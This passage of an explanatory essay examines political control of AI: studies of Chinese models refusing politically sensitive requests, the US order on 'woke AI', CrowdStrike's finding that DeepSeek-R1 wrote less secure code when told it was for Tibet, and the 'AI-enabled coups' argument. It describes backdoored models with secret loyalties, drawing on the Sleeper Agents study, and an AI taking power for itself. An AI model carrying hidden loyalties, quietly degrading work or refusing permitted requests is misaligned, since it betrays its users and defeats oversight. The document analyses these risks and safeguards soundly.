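The same standard also requires some fairness, since nine of its risks concern discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief and nationality. If it were enforced, a model that praised the party but insulted foreigners would do badly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Competition may therefore weaken political control as well as safety work.

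### What Chinese models refuse to do

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same requests set in China, a foreign country or an imaginary place. Chinese models were considerably more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution about politics would not easily explain this difference.

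Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Helping people organise mattered more, and Chinese models were more likely to refuse such requests even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Gary King and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 among Chinese censors, who often left criticism online but removed posts that might bring people onto the streets. But the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some requests for criticism that wouldn't help anyone organise.

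These experiments can't show that Chinese law caused the refusals, but they show that models with downloadable weights also treat China differently. If a foreign company builds a product on such a model, its product may have the same restrictions.

Refusals can also be misleading. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. But some of the refusals in that study meant only that a model didn't recognise the politician.

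Censorship can make a model look safe. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether 19 models will help with information operations, such as spreading propaganda. To separate caution from censorship, the researchers added 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that it has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. Ten models treated these much like other political topics. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of them, compared with 70% of harmless political claims. The researchers concluded that models from two Chinese laboratories seemed cautious partly because they were censored.

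Chinese censorship may also affect models made outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of it in every model tested, using a program that recognised censored text with 91% accuracy. Fortune (2026) describes research in *Nature* on how Chinese propaganda gets into public training data. Beijing may influence American models because it controls so much of what people publish in Chinese, though there is no evidence that it has deliberately manipulated them.

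In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre has a stake in the result, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China, and the White House had instructed it to look for party propaganda in Chinese models. The academic studies make its general finding believable, but the figure of four times depends on which narratives it chose. A fairer comparison would also count how often each model repeats misleading claims by the American government.

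### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government also has a political test for AI, though a much weaker one. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral.

The president's order defines neutrality but names just one "ideological dogma", diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), under which it includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. There had been some real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of popes and Vikings, but a definition that names only one side's beliefs is not very neutral. The order lets a developer build in a political judgement if users ask for it or can easily find out about it.

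Agencies check neutrality mainly by reading what suppliers give them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the president's budget office, requires basic documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. An agency may also ask for the supplier's own bias tests and ask about any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. The rules don't apply to national security systems, although the office encourages agencies to follow them there.

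In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises this reliance on suppliers to evaluate themselves. Users' complaints usually go to the supplier as well. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the government that xAI's Grok was not neutral, citing its answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and answers that cast doubt on the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. If officials overlook bias they agree with, the order in practice enforces a political preference, whatever its wording.

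In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, drafted a contract clause that would have let the government test models for bias without revealing its methods and end a contract if a model failed, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). An official could have rejected almost any model for political reasons. The GSA revised the clause in June after companies objected. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version drops the reference to DEI and gives suppliers an explanation and a chance to fix the problem.

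| | China's standard | The American order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Generative AI services for the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| How officials check | Question banks with pass marks | Mostly suppliers' documents and tests |
| What a company risks | Being unable to launch its service | Losing a government contract |

It is hard to tell whether the order changed any models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published three months after the order, reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than earlier models on roughly 500 questions. OpenAI defined bias itself and used GPT-5 to grade the answers, so the test could miss any bias the grader shared. Anthropic had been publishing bias tests since February 2025, before the order.

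Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic drew attention to its neutrality as the campaign against "woke AI" intensified. The order may have affected what companies advertised more than how they trained their models. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic also conceded there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

### Whether a party line changes whom a model cares about

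Developers can clearly make a model follow a political line, but it is much less certain that doing so distorts the model's concern for people in general.

The refusals Liu and colleagues found affect some people more than others. Someone organising a rally in Shanghai gets less help than someone organising the same rally in Paris. This isn't friendliness limited to one's own nation, since Chinese citizens get less help. Refusing to help plan a rally also doesn't show indifference to the people at it, since the same model might give an injured marcher excellent medical advice.

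In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that, in its tests, code written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 normally had serious security holes 19% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when the model was told that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, which would be a case of emergent misalignment.

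If that is right, political training made the model worse at serving Tibetan customers who had asked nothing political. But CrowdStrike tested only one model and didn't establish the cause. Other unusual details in the instructions might also make the code worse. Researchers could settle this with a comparison like the one suggested for the border system, using a party's political answers as the training data.

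### AI that is loyal to a few people

AI could also be loyal to one leader or a small group rather than a whole party. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this could help a few people seize power. People who attempt coups have always needed others to cooperate, and AI could replace them.

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 12%. If AI takes over 15 of their jobs, the chance that all five remaining officers cooperate is 59%.

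Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys no one else. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them and then sell it to the army. Or a few officials could keep everyone else from using AI that is far better than humans at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

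The full argument depends on AI that is better than people at most tasks, including enough of what soldiers and officials do. But experiments already support the idea of hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A secret loyalty could work similarly, staying hidden until a particular person gave an order.

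Auditors can sometimes find hidden goals in a model. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered one that colleagues had trained into a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. If an army kept both secret from outside auditors, a hidden loyalty would be much harder to find.

Davidson and colleagues propose these safeguards:

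- AI developers should make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to their most capable systems.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers raises the risk of getting at least one model with a secret loyalty. If each supplier has a 5% chance of selling such a model, an army that buys from three has a 14% chance of getting at least one, but only about a one in 8,000 chance that all three are disloyal. Using three suppliers is worth the added risk if the other two systems can stop the disloyal one, but not if any single system could do the damage alone.

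International rivalry works against several of these measures. A government in a hurry may prefer one large secret project, like the AI Manhattan Project that some in Washington want. Such a project would be easier to protect from foreign spies, but fewer people would control the best AI and fewer outsiders could inspect it.

Rules that make AI obey the law would help too, unless the leader controls the parliament and can change the law first.

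A commenter on LessWrong's *AI-enabled coups* thread argues that anyone who used AI to take over a country would also be at risk, because they would have to trust it with enormous power and would have few people left to control it. If the AI had its own aims, it could take that power for itself. So even a leader planning a coup would have a reason to want the AI audited, although the auditors might discover the plot.
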